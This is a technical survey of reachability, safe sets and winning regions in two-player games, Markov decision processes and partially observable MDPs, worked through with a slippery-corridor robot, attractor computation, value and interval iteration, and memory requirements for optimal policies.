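# Reachability and safe sets for learned agents with hidden states and random dynamics

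## States, policies and what counts as a guarantee

Reachability analysis is the study of where an agent can steer a system. It identifies the starting states from which the agent can bring the system to a target state, and those from which it can keep the system out of bad states forever. The second group is called the safe set. Much of the theory grew up in logic and program verification, where the agent is a controller and its environment is treated as an opponent. *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) is a book-length treatment of this work. Agents that learn by trial and error must also deal with actions whose outcomes are partly random and sensors that show only part of the state. Randomness and partial sensing both affect what an agent can guarantee and how much it has to remember for the guarantee to hold.

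### A corridor with a slippery floor

A state describes the system at one moment, completely enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. In each state the agent picks an action, and the system transitions to a next state. The rule the agent uses to pick actions is called a policy, or a strategy in game theory.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the example of a robot in a corridor of three cells, left, middle and right. The robot can try to step left or right. Suppose we put a charger in the right cell and make that cell the target. If every step succeeded, the policy "step right" would take the robot from the left cell to the charger in two moves, and the problem would just be finding a path. On a slippery floor, a step may move the robot one cell or leave it in place, so whether the policy reaches the charger depends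 on what determines the outcome of each step.

If an opponent decides whether each attempt to move succeeds, it can hold the robot in place every time, so no policy guarantees that the robot reaches the charger. This is a two-player game. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) defines such a game by finitely many states, finitely many actions and a list of permitted transitions. Player 1 picks an action, and Player 2 picks any permitted next state. Many texts instead divide the states between the players and let the owner of the current state choose the next one. The opponent can stand for anything about the surroundings that the designer cannot predict and prefers not to make assumptions about.

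If chance decides the outcome of each action instead, the model replaces the list of permitted transitions with a probability for each next state, given the current state and the action. This model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. In Garrido-Merchán's corridor, a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2. A robot in the middle cell that keeps trying to step right is still there after n attempts with probability 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.00032 after five attempts and tends to zero. This policy fails completely against an opponent, but here it brings the robot to the charger with probability 1.

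In the last variation, the robot cannot see its own position. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation after each action instead of seeing the state. Karl Johan Åström introduced the model in 1965, and people have since used it for robot navigation with noisy sensors, medical treatment planning and dialogue systems. In the extreme case, the robot has no sensors. It starts in the middle cell and has one more action, "plug in", which connects it to the charger if it is in the right cell and permanently breaks the plug anywhere else. The target is now the state "charging". Once the robot is in the right cell, moving right again only presses it against the wall.

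A robot that could see would step right until it saw the charger, then plug in, and succeed with probability 1. The blind robot has to decide how many steps to try before plugging in. If it tries n steps, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.8 for one step, 0.96 for two and 0.992 for three, but below 1 for every n. This is a version of the four-state example, with actions "wait" and "commit", in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024).

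### Objectives

A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that the model allows, and an objective specifies which runs are good. A run meets a reachability objective if it visits a target state. It meets a safety objective if it never visits a bad state, so safety is the negation of reachability with the bad states as targets. It meets a reach-avoid objective if it visits a target state without entering a bad state on the way.

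A policy can sometimes stay safe by doing nothing useful. The blind robot keeps its plug intact forever if it never tries to plug in, but then it never charges. Reach-avoid objectives exclude such policies because they also require reaching a target. Mathematically, they add little to reachability, because we can change the model so that no transition leaves a bad state, and a run that enters one then can't reach the target. In the corridor, the robot already can't charge once the plug is broken, so "charge" and "charge without first breaking the plug" are the same objective.

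### Grades of guarantee

When outcomes are random, "the policy achieves the objective" can mean several things. The table lists these meanings from strongest to weakest and applies each to the plug-in task, where the slip probability is 0.2.

| Guarantee | What it requires | Robot sees its position | Blind robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | One policy under which every possible run meets the objective | no | no |
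| Almost-sure | One policy that meets it with probability 1 | yes | no |
| Limit-sure | For every number below 1, some policy that meets it with at least that probability | yes | yes |
| Above a threshold, here 0.99 | Some policy that meets it with at least the stated probability | yes | yes |
| Positive | Some policy that meets it with probability above 0 | yes | yes |

A sure guarantee must hold on every possible run, however improbable. The run in which the robot slips at every attempt has probability zero but is still possible, so it alone is enough to break the guarantee. Sure guarantees suit games, where an opponent could choose exactly that run. Requiring one in an MDP in effect lets an opponent make the random choices.

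An almost-sure guarantee requires a single policy that reaches the target with probability 1. A limit-sure guarantee allows a different policy for each permitted failure probability above zero. This is equivalent to a reachability value of 1, where the value is the highest probability of reaching the target that policies can achieve or approach. The blind robot has only a limit-sure guarantee, because any policy that ever plugs in has some probability of doing so after finitely many steps, when the robot may still be in the middle cell, and a policy that never plugs in never charges. Asadi and colleagues point out that in an MDP whose state the agent sees, any limit-sure target is also almost-sure.

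Hidden states hardly matter when a guarantee requires only positive probability. Chatterjee and colleagues show that an agent can reach a target with positive probability whenever the transition graph contains a path to it. A policy that chooses uniformly among all actions at every step will follow that path with positive probability, and it needs no observations.

For safety objectives, a policy that avoids the bad states almost surely also avoids them surely, as Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008) note in their paper on games where neither player sees everything, *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*. A run that enters a bad state does so after finitely many transitions, each with a probability above zero, and the product of those probabilities is also above zero. So if failure has probability 0, no possible run fails. Reachability lacks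 this property because a run fails only by never reaching the target, which takes infinitely many transitions.

In this literature, questions about probability 1 or probability above 0 are called qualitative, and questions about a threshold in between are called quantitative. Asadi and colleagues defend qualitative questions on practical grounds, because models are simplified, their probabilities are imprecise, and the right threshold is hard to choose. In the corridor, raising the slip probability from 0.2 to 0.5 would not change any "yes" or "no" in the table, but the blind robot would need seven steps instead of three to exceed a probability of 0.99.

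### What a policy remembers

In general, a policy can use the whole history of observations and actions, and it can be randomised, meaning that it draws each action from a probability distribution. A finite-memory policy keeps only one of finitely many memory values. One function picks the action from the memory value and the current observation, and another updates the memory value after each step. A memoryless policy has a single memory value, so it depends only on the current state or, if the state is hidden, on the current observation. A deterministic memoryless policy is called positional.

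The plug-in task shows how these kinds of policy differ. A positional policy is enough for the robot that sees its position, since it can step right in the middle cell and plug in once it reaches the right cell. The blind robot always receives the same empty observation, so a positional policy makes it repeat one action for ever. It either keeps stepping and never charges, or plugs in immediately and breaks the plug, so its success probability is 0. A deterministic policy with n + 1 memory values can count n steps and then plug in, which succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ. Higher probabilities therefore require more memory.

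Randomisation can replace the counter. Suppose the blind robot has no memory and, at each moment, plugs in with a small probability ε and otherwise steps right. It succeeds if it leaves the middle cell before it first tries the plug, which happens with probability 0.8(1 − ε) / (0.8(1 − ε) + ε). This is about 0.988 for ε = 0.01 and tends to 1 as ε shrinks. But at ε = 0 the robot never plugs in, so the probability drops to 0. Asadi and colleagues point out that, because of this kind of jump, the policies in a limit-sure sequence can keep improving while the policy they converge to is worthless.

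### Beliefs and belief supports

Between a bare counter and the full history lies a natural summary of what the agent knows. The belief is the probability of each state given everything the agent has done and observed. Bayes' rule updates it. Write b(s) for the current belief in state s, and T(o, s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and yields observation o. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

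$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\,T(o, s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_{s} b(s)\,T(o, s'' \mid s, a)}.$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in s′ and seeing o, and the denominator rescales the updated beliefs to sum to 1. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a stationary object is in one of two rooms, and a sensor reports the correct room with probability 0.85. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each room. After one report of "left", its belief in the left room is (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second report of "left" raises it to 0.9698.

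The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. In the two-room example it contains both rooms, even after a hundred reports of "left", because every report could have been wrong. The blind robot's support is {middle, right} from the end of its first step until it plugs in, while its belief in the middle cell falls from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.008. The support leaves out these probabilities, but a system with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, which is 15 for the four states of the plug-in task. A policy that tracks only the support therefore needs finite memory, whereas one that tracks the exact belief may need infinite memory, since even a small POMDP can produce infinitely many beliefs. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, name this infinite set of beliefs among the reasons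 why POMDPs are hard to analyse.

### Reinforcement learning and discounted reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent improves its policy from experience, usually without access to the transition probabilities. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and the method adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A policy's value function gives the expected discounted total reward from each state onwards. Discounting is convenient because the standard computation, which repeatedly re-estimates each state's value from the values of its successors, then converges to a single answer.

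In the original corridor task, Garrido-Merchán gives a reward of 1 for entering the right cell, which is the target, and sets γ = 0.9. From the middle cell, a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns the reward; with probability 0.2, the robot tries again one step later. The value V of the middle cell therefore satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.9756. The same reasoning gives 0.8566 for the left cell. The robot reaches the target with probability 1 from both cells, so these values are below 1 only because of delay. We cannot tell this from the value alone, because a robot that entered the target on its first step with probability 0.8566, and otherwise never reached it, would also have a value of 0.8566.

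The discounted value can still be read as a probability, but of a different event. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The value 0.9756 is then the probability that the robot enters the right cell before a random cut-off stops it. Similarly, *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that the discounted reach-avoid problem amounts to reaching the target before entering the bad set and before a random time.

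An agent that may be cut off at a random time may prefer a quick policy that sometimes fails to a slower one that always succeeds. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) construct a small MDP that shows this conflict in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on shortening the reasoning of language models. The reliable policy always succeeds, at step 3 or, with probability q, at step 4. The quick policy ends at step 2 and succeeds only with probability p. Their discounted values are (1 − q)γ² + qγ³ and pγ, respectively. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the quick policy fails one time in ten, yet at γ = 0.9 it has the higher value, 0.81 against about 0.77. At γ = 0.95 the reliable policy has the higher value, about 0.88 against 0.86.

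Ayoub and colleagues also prove that every discount factor close enough to 1 ranks policies by success probability and uses speed only to break ties, provided that tasks have bounded length and a single success-or-failure reward at the end, and that the set of candidate policies is finite. More generally, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) contains a proof that the best discounted value of reaching a state tends to the true reachability probability as γ approaches 1. However, how close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. In the example above, for any fixed γ, a quick policy with p between γ and 1 beats the reliable one.

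The mismatch disappears without discounting. If the agent earns 1 on its first visit to the target and nothing otherwise, its expected total reward equals its probability of reaching the target. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) uses this standard fact to treat reachability as a reward objective. Maximising this probability still does not guarantee that it meets a required level. The best policy may succeed with probability 0.6, and a learning method can find a good policy without proving how good it is.

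### Three questions

For a given objective and grade of guarantee, the winning region is the set of all states, or all belief supports if the state is hidden, from which some policy gives that guarantee. For a safety objective, the winning region is the safe set. In a two-player game with a visible state, the winning region for reaching a target is called the attractor. In reinforcement learning, a component called a shield blocks or replaces actions that would take the agent out of a winning region.

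Can an algorithm compute the winning region or the reachability value from a model? Without a model, can an agent learn either from samples?

Chatterjee and colleagues write that a policy may need memory when the state is hidden, even for plain reachability and safety, whereas memoryless policies suffice in MDPs with a visible state.

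## Games and chance with a visible state, 1950s to 1990s

When the agent can see the state, an algorithm can find the winning region by working backwards from the target, and a policy that needs no memory can win from there. The computation is simplest in a two-player game without chance, where the current state determines whether the agent or the opponent picks the next one.

### The attractor

The algorithm collects the states from which the agent can force a visit to the target. It starts with the target states alone. In each round it adds every agent state with at least one successor in the set, because the agent can move there, and every opponent state whose successors all lie in the set, because the opponent has nowhere else to go. When a round adds nothing, the set is the attractor. Write T for the target, V₁ for the agent's states, V₂ for the opponent's states and E(v) for the successors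 of v. Then

$$A_0 = T, \qquad A_{i+1} = A_i \cup \{v \in V_1 : E(v) \cap A_i \neq \emptyset\} \cup \{v \in V_2 : E(v) \subseteq A_i\}.$$

*Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) cites a 1998 paper by Zielonka for the definition of an attractor. The table shows the algorithm applied to a graph with five states.

| State | Who moves | Successors | Round that adds it |
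|---|---|---|---|
| t | nobody (target) | t | 0 |
| 3 | agent | t, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | opponent | 3, t | 2 |
| 1 | agent | 2, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | opponent | 4, 1 | never |

State 2 enters the set only in round 2, because in round 1 the opponent could still move from it to state 3, which was not yet in the set. State 4 never enters, because it is one of its own successors. The attractor of t is {t, 3, 2, 1}.

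The rank of a state is the number of the round that adds it. Giannetti's *Games on Graphs: A Time-Efficient Algorithm for Solving Finite Reachability and Safety Games* uses ranks to prove that the agent wins from every state in the attractor. An agent state of positive rank has a successor of lower rank, and the policy moves there. An opponent state of positive rank has only successors of lower rank, so every opponent move also lowers the rank. Ranks are whole numbers and cannot keep falling, so the run reaches rank 0, which is the target. In the example, the agent moves from 1 to 2 and from 3 to t, and a run from state 1 takes at most three moves. The policy is positional, since it depends only on the current state and never randomises, and the same policy works from every state in the attractor.

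The opponent wins from every state outside the attractor. An agent state there has no successor in the attractor, and an opponent state there has at least one successor outside it, because the algorithm would otherwise have added the state. The opponent can therefore keep the run outside forever by always choosing such a successor. A set in which the opponent can hold the agent this way is called a trap for the agent, and here the trap is {4}. More memory would not help the agent escape, because none of its moves leads out. The opponent's policy is also positional, and every state is winning for exactly one player.

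A naive implementation would rescan the whole graph in every round. A faster one keeps, for each opponent state, a count of the successors still outside the set. When a state joins, the algorithm follows its incoming edges backwards. It adds any agent state it reaches. For an opponent state, it lowers the count by one and adds the state once the count is zero. In the example, adding t leads the algorithm to add state 3 and lower the count of state 2 from two to one. Adding state 3 lowers that count to zero, so state 2 joins, followed by state 1. Adding state 1 lowers the count of state 4 to one, where it stays. The algorithm examines each edge once, so its running time is proportional to the number of states plus edges. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on these games, Fijalkow (2026) calls this linear-time algorithm the most fundamental result in the book.

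### Safety as the dual problem

For a safety objective, the players swap roles, and the opponent tries to reach a bad state. Its attractor to the bad states contains every state from which the agent can't prevent failure, and the remaining states form the safe set. We can also compute the safe set directly by starting with all states that are not bad and repeatedly deleting agent states with no successor left in the set and opponent states with a successor outside it. If state 4 is the only bad state in the example, no other state is deleted, because the agent can avoid 4 from both 1 and 3. The safe set is {t, 1, 2, 3}. Differential games pose the same problem in continuous time.

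A safety policy may choose any move that stays in the safe set, but a reachability policy must also lower the rank, because an agent can stay in the attractor forever without reaching t. Suppose we add an edge from state 3 to state 1. The attractor does not change, but an agent that moves from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 1 may circle through 1, 2 and 3 forever.

The equations behind the two computations differ in the same way. The attractor is the least set satisfying the condition that a state belongs to the set if and only if it is a target, an agent state with a successor in the set, or an opponent state with all its successors in the set. The set of all five states also satisfies this condition, but state 4 then qualifies only because its successors, 4 and 1, are both in the set, so its membership depends on itself. Fijalkow and colleagues use Kleene's fixed-point theorem, which says that repeatedly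 applying a monotone operation on a finite ordered structure, starting from the least element, leads to the operation's least fixed point. Safety needs the greatest solution of its own equation, because looping forever is an acceptable way to stay safe.

### Replacing the opponent with chance

Suppose now that chance moves at state 4 and takes each edge with probability ½. A run that enters state 4 is still there after n moves with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is below 0.001 after ten moves. The run eventually moves to state 1 with probability 1, and from there the agent forces a visit to t as before. The agent can therefore reach t with probability 1 from every state. This holds for any probabilities at state 4, as long as both edges remain possible.

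Computing the attractor as though an opponent still moved at 4 would have given a correct but incomplete result. A policy that wins against an opponent wins on every run the graph permits, and chance can only produce those runs, so it is safe to treat chance as an opponent. It is also pessimistic, because an opponent can repeat the loop at 4 for ever, while chance does so with probability 0.

The game analysis is not too pessimistic when safety must hold with probability 1, because a policy that avoids bad states almost surely also avoids them surely. It becomes too pessimistic once a small probability of failure is acceptable. For example, if each action has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a machine, no state counts as safe in the game analysis, even though the machine would probably survive a thousand actions.

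Treating an opponent as chance is more dangerous than treating chance as an opponent. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent among other agents faces an MDP only if the others keep their behaviour fixed, which they don't do when they are learning too. Someone who had watched an opponent leave state 4 half the time might model it as a coin flip and conclude that the agent always reaches t, but the opponent could then stay at 4 and prevent this.

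### Reaching the target with probability 1 in an MDP

To find the states of an MDP from which the agent can reach the target almost surely, an algorithm needs only the graph of possible transitions:

1. Delete every state from which no path leads to the target.
2. Delete every action that can lead to a deleted state.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

For example, a robot might be able to reach a charger by a bridge or a muddy road. The bridge leads to the charger with probability 0.99 and to an inescapable ditch with probability 0.01. Each attempt at the road succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the robot at the start. The algorithm deletes the ditch and then the bridge. It keeps the start because the road still leads from there to the charger, and a robot that keeps trying the road arrives with probability 1. Without the road, the algorithm would have deleted the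 start in the next round, because no path to the charger would have remained.

A positional policy is enough on the states that remain. In each one, the agent takes a remaining action that has some chance of moving it one step closer to the target. Suppose N states remain and every possible transition has probability at least δ. Within N − 1 moves, the agent reaches the target with probability at least δ^(N−1). If it fails, it is still in a remaining state, so it has at least the same chance over the next N − 1 moves. The probability that it fails k times in a row is at most (1 − δ^(N−1))^k, which tends to zero as k grows. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument in its proof for games.

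No policy can reach the target almost surely from a deleted state. A state deleted in the first round has no path to the target. An action that can lead to such a state has a positive probability of failure, so a policy that succeeds with probability 1 can't use it. The same reasoning applies to every later round. Each round takes linear time, and there are at most as many rounds as states.

### The equation for the reachability value

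If the agent can't reach the target almost surely, the next question is how high a probability it can achieve. Let V(s) be the reachability value of state s and P(s, a, s′) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, state the standard equation, which for an MDP is

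$$V(s) = 1 \text{ if } s \in T, \qquad V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s') \text{ otherwise.}$$

Value iteration starts with 1 at the target states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After i rounds, the number at s is the highest probability of reaching the target within i steps. These numbers never fall, and they converge to V.

The equation can have other solutions. Take a state s with two actions. "Wait" returns to s. "Try" leads to the target, to a dead end, or back to s, with probability 1/3 each. The dead end only leads to itself, so its own equation says that its value equals itself, and any number will do. We know from the graph that the target is unreachable from there and can set its value to 0. The equation for s then becomes

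$$V(s) = \max\{V(s),\; \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}V(s)\}.$$

Every number from ½ to 1 satisfies the equation. The true value is ½, because an agent that keeps trying is equally likely to end in the target and in the dead end. The higher solutions arise because "wait" keeps the agent in s, so the value of s can be justified by itself, as happened with state 4 in the two-player game.

The least solution is always the right one. Value iteration starts at or below every solution between 0 and 1, and applying the right-hand side preserves this order, so every later estimate and the limit also stay at or below every solution. For the probability of staying safe, the iteration starts at 1 outside the bad states and decreases to the greatest solution.

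An action can attain the maximum without being optimal, even when there are only finitely many actions. At V(s) = ½, both actions attain the maximum, but an agent that always waits never reaches the target. Fijalkow and colleagues warn against treating every such action as optimal in stochastic reachability games. An optimal policy has to choose, among the actions that attain the maximum, one that may bring the agent closer to the target. The expected value then stays constant, and with probability 1 the run ends either in the target, where the value is 1, or in a state with value 0. The probability of reaching the target therefore equals the value at the start.

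In a finite MDP, such a choice is available in every state with a positive value. As a result, some positional policy attains the highest possible reachability probability (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018, *Sound Value Iteration*), so neither memory nor randomisation can improve on it.

### When to stop the iteration

Value iteration usually approaches the value without reaching it, so many programs stop when two successive rounds differ by less than a chosen precision. This is unsound, because the estimates can change slowly while they are still far from the answer. Quatmann and Katoen tested two probabilistic model checkers, PRISM and Storm, on an MDP whose maximal reachability probability is 0.75. With the precision set to 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. Tightening it to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, which is still off by far more than 10⁻⁸.

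Interval iteration avoids this by computing a lower and an upper bound together. The lower bound starts at 0 and the upper bound at 1 in every state whose value is not already known. Once the two differ by less than 2ε, their midpoint is within ε of the true value. But the upper bound can converge to one of the equation's other solutions. The table shows what happens at s with and without the "wait" action.

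| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound with "wait" | Upper bound without "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 1 | 5/9 |
| 3 | 13/27 | 1 | 14/27 |

Without "wait", the gap shrinks by a factor of three each round, and twelve rounds are enough for an error below 10⁻⁶. Removing "wait" is harmless because the action only returns the agent to where it was.

Křetínský and colleagues use the same numbers in an example where the agent can move back and forth between two states, p and q. These states form an end component, which is a set of states with some of their actions. The actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in it to any other. In an MDP, it can do this with probability 1, so all states in an end component have the same value. An algorithm can therefore merge them into a single state that keeps only the actions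 leading out. Under any policy, a run eventually stays in one end component with probability 1. Once the algorithm has merged the components and set the value of dead ends to 0, every run ends in the target or a dead end with probability 1, so the equation has a single solution and the bounds meet.

On the MDP for which ordinary value iteration gave a misleading result, interval iteration gave a correct one but took about 300,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen propose a variant that needs no starting bounds. For a fixed policy, it tracks the probability of having reached the target within k steps and the probability of still being undecided after k steps. In the example, one try from s, the only undecided state, reaches the target with probability 1/3 and remains undecided with probability 1/3. Dividing the probability of success by the probability of a decided outcome gives (1/3) / (1 − 1/3)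 = ½. After one step, the variant therefore computes the probability of eventually reaching the target as 1/3 + 1/3 × ½ = ½. In larger models, the lowest and highest such ratios over the undecided states provide the two bounds. On their benchmarks, the variant was about 20% faster on average.

Rounding is another source of error, since it can push a computed lower bound slightly above the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses the difference between the exact arithmetic the algorithm assumes and the floating-point arithmetic computers perform. Linear programming can solve MDPs in polynomial time, but Křetínský and colleagues note that it performs poorly on larger models, which is why most tools iterate.

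### Stochastic games

Many systems contain both chance and an opponent. In Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games, introduced in 1953, two players act at the same time and the environment responds at random. Anne Condon's 1992 paper on the complexity of stochastic games studied the turn-based kind, in which one player or chance controls each state. The five-state graph with chance at state 4 and an opponent at state 2 is a small turn-based stochastic game.

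The value equation changes only at the opponent's states, where a minimum replaces the maximum. In a finite turn-based game, both players have optimal positional policies. Condon used this to show that deciding whether the value is at least ½ is in both NP and coNP, so a "yes" and a "no" each have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The proof is a positional policy for one of the players. Fixing that policy turns the game into an MDP for the other player, which linear programming can solve. If good policies needed large memories, they would be too long to serve as proofs.

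With an opponent, merging end components no longer works, because states in the same component can have different values. Křetínský and colleagues discuss an example in which the agent owns states s and q, and the opponent owns state p between them. The agent can leave from s with a value of, say, 0.4 or from q with a value of 0.9, and it can also move from either state to p. At p, the opponent chooses between s and q. If the agent controlled all three states, it would go to q from any of them and get 0.9. But the opponent always chooses s, so s and p have value 0.4 and only q has value 0.9. Which states can be merged therefore depends on the values that the algorithm is trying to compute.

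Křetínský and colleagues get around this in two ways. One of their algorithms fixes a policy for the opponent and solves the resulting MDP. This gives an upper bound, because the agent can do at least as well against a fixed policy as against the best opponent. Fixing a policy for the agent similarly gives a lower bound, and value iteration supplies better and better policies to try. The other algorithm groups states that currently appear to belong together, lowers their upper bounds to the best value available on leaving the group, and revises the groups in later rounds.

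### Simultaneous moves

When both players choose at once, a deterministic positional policy can fail to guarantee anything. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the agent's choice can always win. Randomising prevents this, but it does not solve a harder problem in reachability games.

Kiefer and colleagues trace the snowball game to Kumar and Shiau (1981) and Everett (1957). The agent hides behind a bush and wants to get home, and the opponent has a single snowball. Each round, the agent hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws.

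| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hides | same situation again | agent gets home |
| Agent runs | agent gets home | snowball hits the agent |

Suppose the agent runs with probability ε in every round and the opponent throws with probability x. The agent's probability p of getting home satisfies

$$p = \varepsilon(1-x) + (1-\varepsilon)x + (1-\varepsilon)(1-x)\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - \frac{x\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + x(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

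This probability is at least 1 − ε for every x. The opponent does best by throwing in the first round, which hits the agent with probability ε. An agent that runs with probability 0.01 therefore gets home with probability at least 0.99. Smaller values of ε bring this probability as close to 1 as we like.

No policy guarantees success with probability 1. If the agent never runs, the opponent can wait forever. If the agent has a positive probability of running in some round, the opponent can wait until that round and then throw. The value of 1 is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure, as it was for the blind robot with its plug. In the snowball game, however, the agent sees the state perfectly and is unaware only of the opponent's current choice.

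Value iteration had no sound stopping rule for these games until *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025). The paper's algorithm finds sets of states in which a run could get stuck and lowers the upper bounds on their values to the best value the agent can obtain by leaving.

### Where an optimal policy exists without memory

Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux showed in 2022 that if an agent has an optimal policy in a finite game, it has one that needs no memory, provided that the policy may randomise. Kiefer and colleagues gave a simpler proof in 2024 and extended the result to agents with infinitely many actions, as long as the states and the opponent's actions are finite in number. For every ε > 0, a single memoryless policy comes within ε of the value from every state and is optimal from every state that has an optimal policy.

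Their proof turns reachability into safety, which is easier because a safety policy only has to avoid lowering the value. They first pick a number of moves n within which the agent can reach the target with a probability close to the value. Then they change the game so that every move has a small extra probability of ending in a losing state. If this extra probability is ε/n per move, it lowers the agent's probability of reaching the target within n moves by at most ε. With probability 1, a run of the changed game reaches either the target or the losing state, so avoiding the losing state amounts to reaching the target. With finitely many actions, the agent has an optimal memoryless policy for this safety objective, and the same policy does at least as well in the original game. To get a policy that is exactly optimal wherever possible, they add the losing probability more selectively, so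 that the value stays the same in states that have an optimal policy.

Whether the action set is finite matters for safety even in an MDP with a single working state. Suppose the agent has actions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and action j breaks the system with probability 2^−(j+1). An agent that uses action 10, then 11, then 12 and so on fails with total probability below 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Starting from a later action makes this risk as small as desired, so the supremum over all policies of the probability of staying safe is 1. No memoryless policy comes close to this value, because it draws its action from the same distribution at every step, runs the same positive risk each time and eventually fails with probability 1.

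A different failure occurs when the opponent has infinitely many actions. In another example from Kiefer and colleagues, the opponent first picks a number q above ½ and below 1. With probability q the agent then plays the snowball game, and otherwise it loses at once. The value is ½, since the opponent can pick q as close to ½ as it likes. An agent that remembers q can secure ½ by running with probability q − ½ in each round. If q is 0.6, it runs with probability 0.1 and succeeds with probability at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A memoryless agent must use the same probability of running for every q. If it always runs with probability 0.1, the opponent can pick q = 0.51 and throw at once, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.51 × 0.9 = 0.459.

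When the opponent chooses a q above ½, it gives the agent a small advantage. The agent needs to know the size of this advantage unless the game has finitely many states and opponent actions, in which case every advantage exceeds some fixed minimum. With infinitely many states, the opponent can give smaller and smaller advantages and delay the agent forever. Kiefer and colleagues describe a turn-based game on an infinite chain of states where the agent should continue along the chain until the opponent gives it an advantage, and then leave. Leaving earlier lowers the agent's value, and never leaving lets the opponent keep it from the target. If the agent's policy depends only on its current place in the chain, it can't take into account whether the opponent has already given it an advantage.

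The table gives the memory requirements that Kiefer and colleagues report for reachability. A step counter is an unbounded clock, so it is a form of infinite memory.

| Model | Does an optimal policy always exist? | Memory for an optimal policy, where one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Finite MDP or turn-based stochastic game | yes | none; deterministic |
| Finite game with simultaneous moves | no | none; may need randomisation |
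| MDP with countably many states | no | none; deterministic |
| Turn-based game with countably many states, finitely many moves in each | no | a step counter and one bit |
| Simultaneous-move game with countably many states, finitely many actions in each | no | a step counter and finite private memory may not be enough |

Policies that only need to come close to the value can be simpler. With countably many states and finitely many actions in each, a randomised memoryless policy always suffices, although it may have to depend on the starting state. With one bit of memory, the same policy can work from every starting state. If the opponent may also have infinitely many actions, coming close to the value can require infinite memory.

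The results for infinite MDPs go back to Donald Ornstein, who proved in 1969 that positional policies come arbitrarily close to the reachability value. If we treat the blind robot's belief as the state, we get an MDP with infinitely many states. Under one positional policy in that MDP, the robot plugs in as soon as the probability it assigns to being in the middle cell drops below 0.01, but it must count its steps to follow this policy.

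## Hidden states and sets of possible states, 1984 to 2010

An agent that cannot see the state can still work out which states are possible and plan for all of them. John Reif turned this idea into an algorithm for two-player games with private information. The standard reference is Reif (1984), *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*. However, Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, trace the construction to a 1979 conference paper.

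### The subset construction

The construction replaces the original game with a larger one in which nothing is hidden. Each position of the larger game is a set K, which contains the original states that fit everything the agent has done and observed. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, write the update after action a and observation o as

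$$K' = \mathrm{Post}_a(K) \cap \gamma(o).$$

Here Post_a(K) contains every state that a can lead to from some state in K, and γ(o) contains every state that produces the observation o. In the larger game, the opponent picks the next observation from the possible ones, and the targets are the sets that contain only target states. The opponent could have steered the original game to any state in K without changing what the agent observed, so a policy that wins for certain must win from all of them. The agent therefore has a sure win in one game exactly when it has one in the other, and the attractor computation finds it.

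The drawback is that the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. An agent that wins from a set K also wins from every subset of K, because it then knows more about the current state. The 2007 algorithm therefore saves space by storing only the winning sets that are not contained in larger winning sets.

In Reif's own formulation, the agent chooses what the next position will look like instead of choosing an action. Positions that look the same must therefore offer moves that look the same. *On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information* (2015) gives an example in which they don't. The opponent secretly moves to one of two positions that look alike. Each has a single onward move, one winning for the agent and the other losing, and these moves lead to positions that look different. Reif's algorithm treats the two appearances as options open to the agent and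 wrongly reports a win, although the opponent's move has already decided the outcome.

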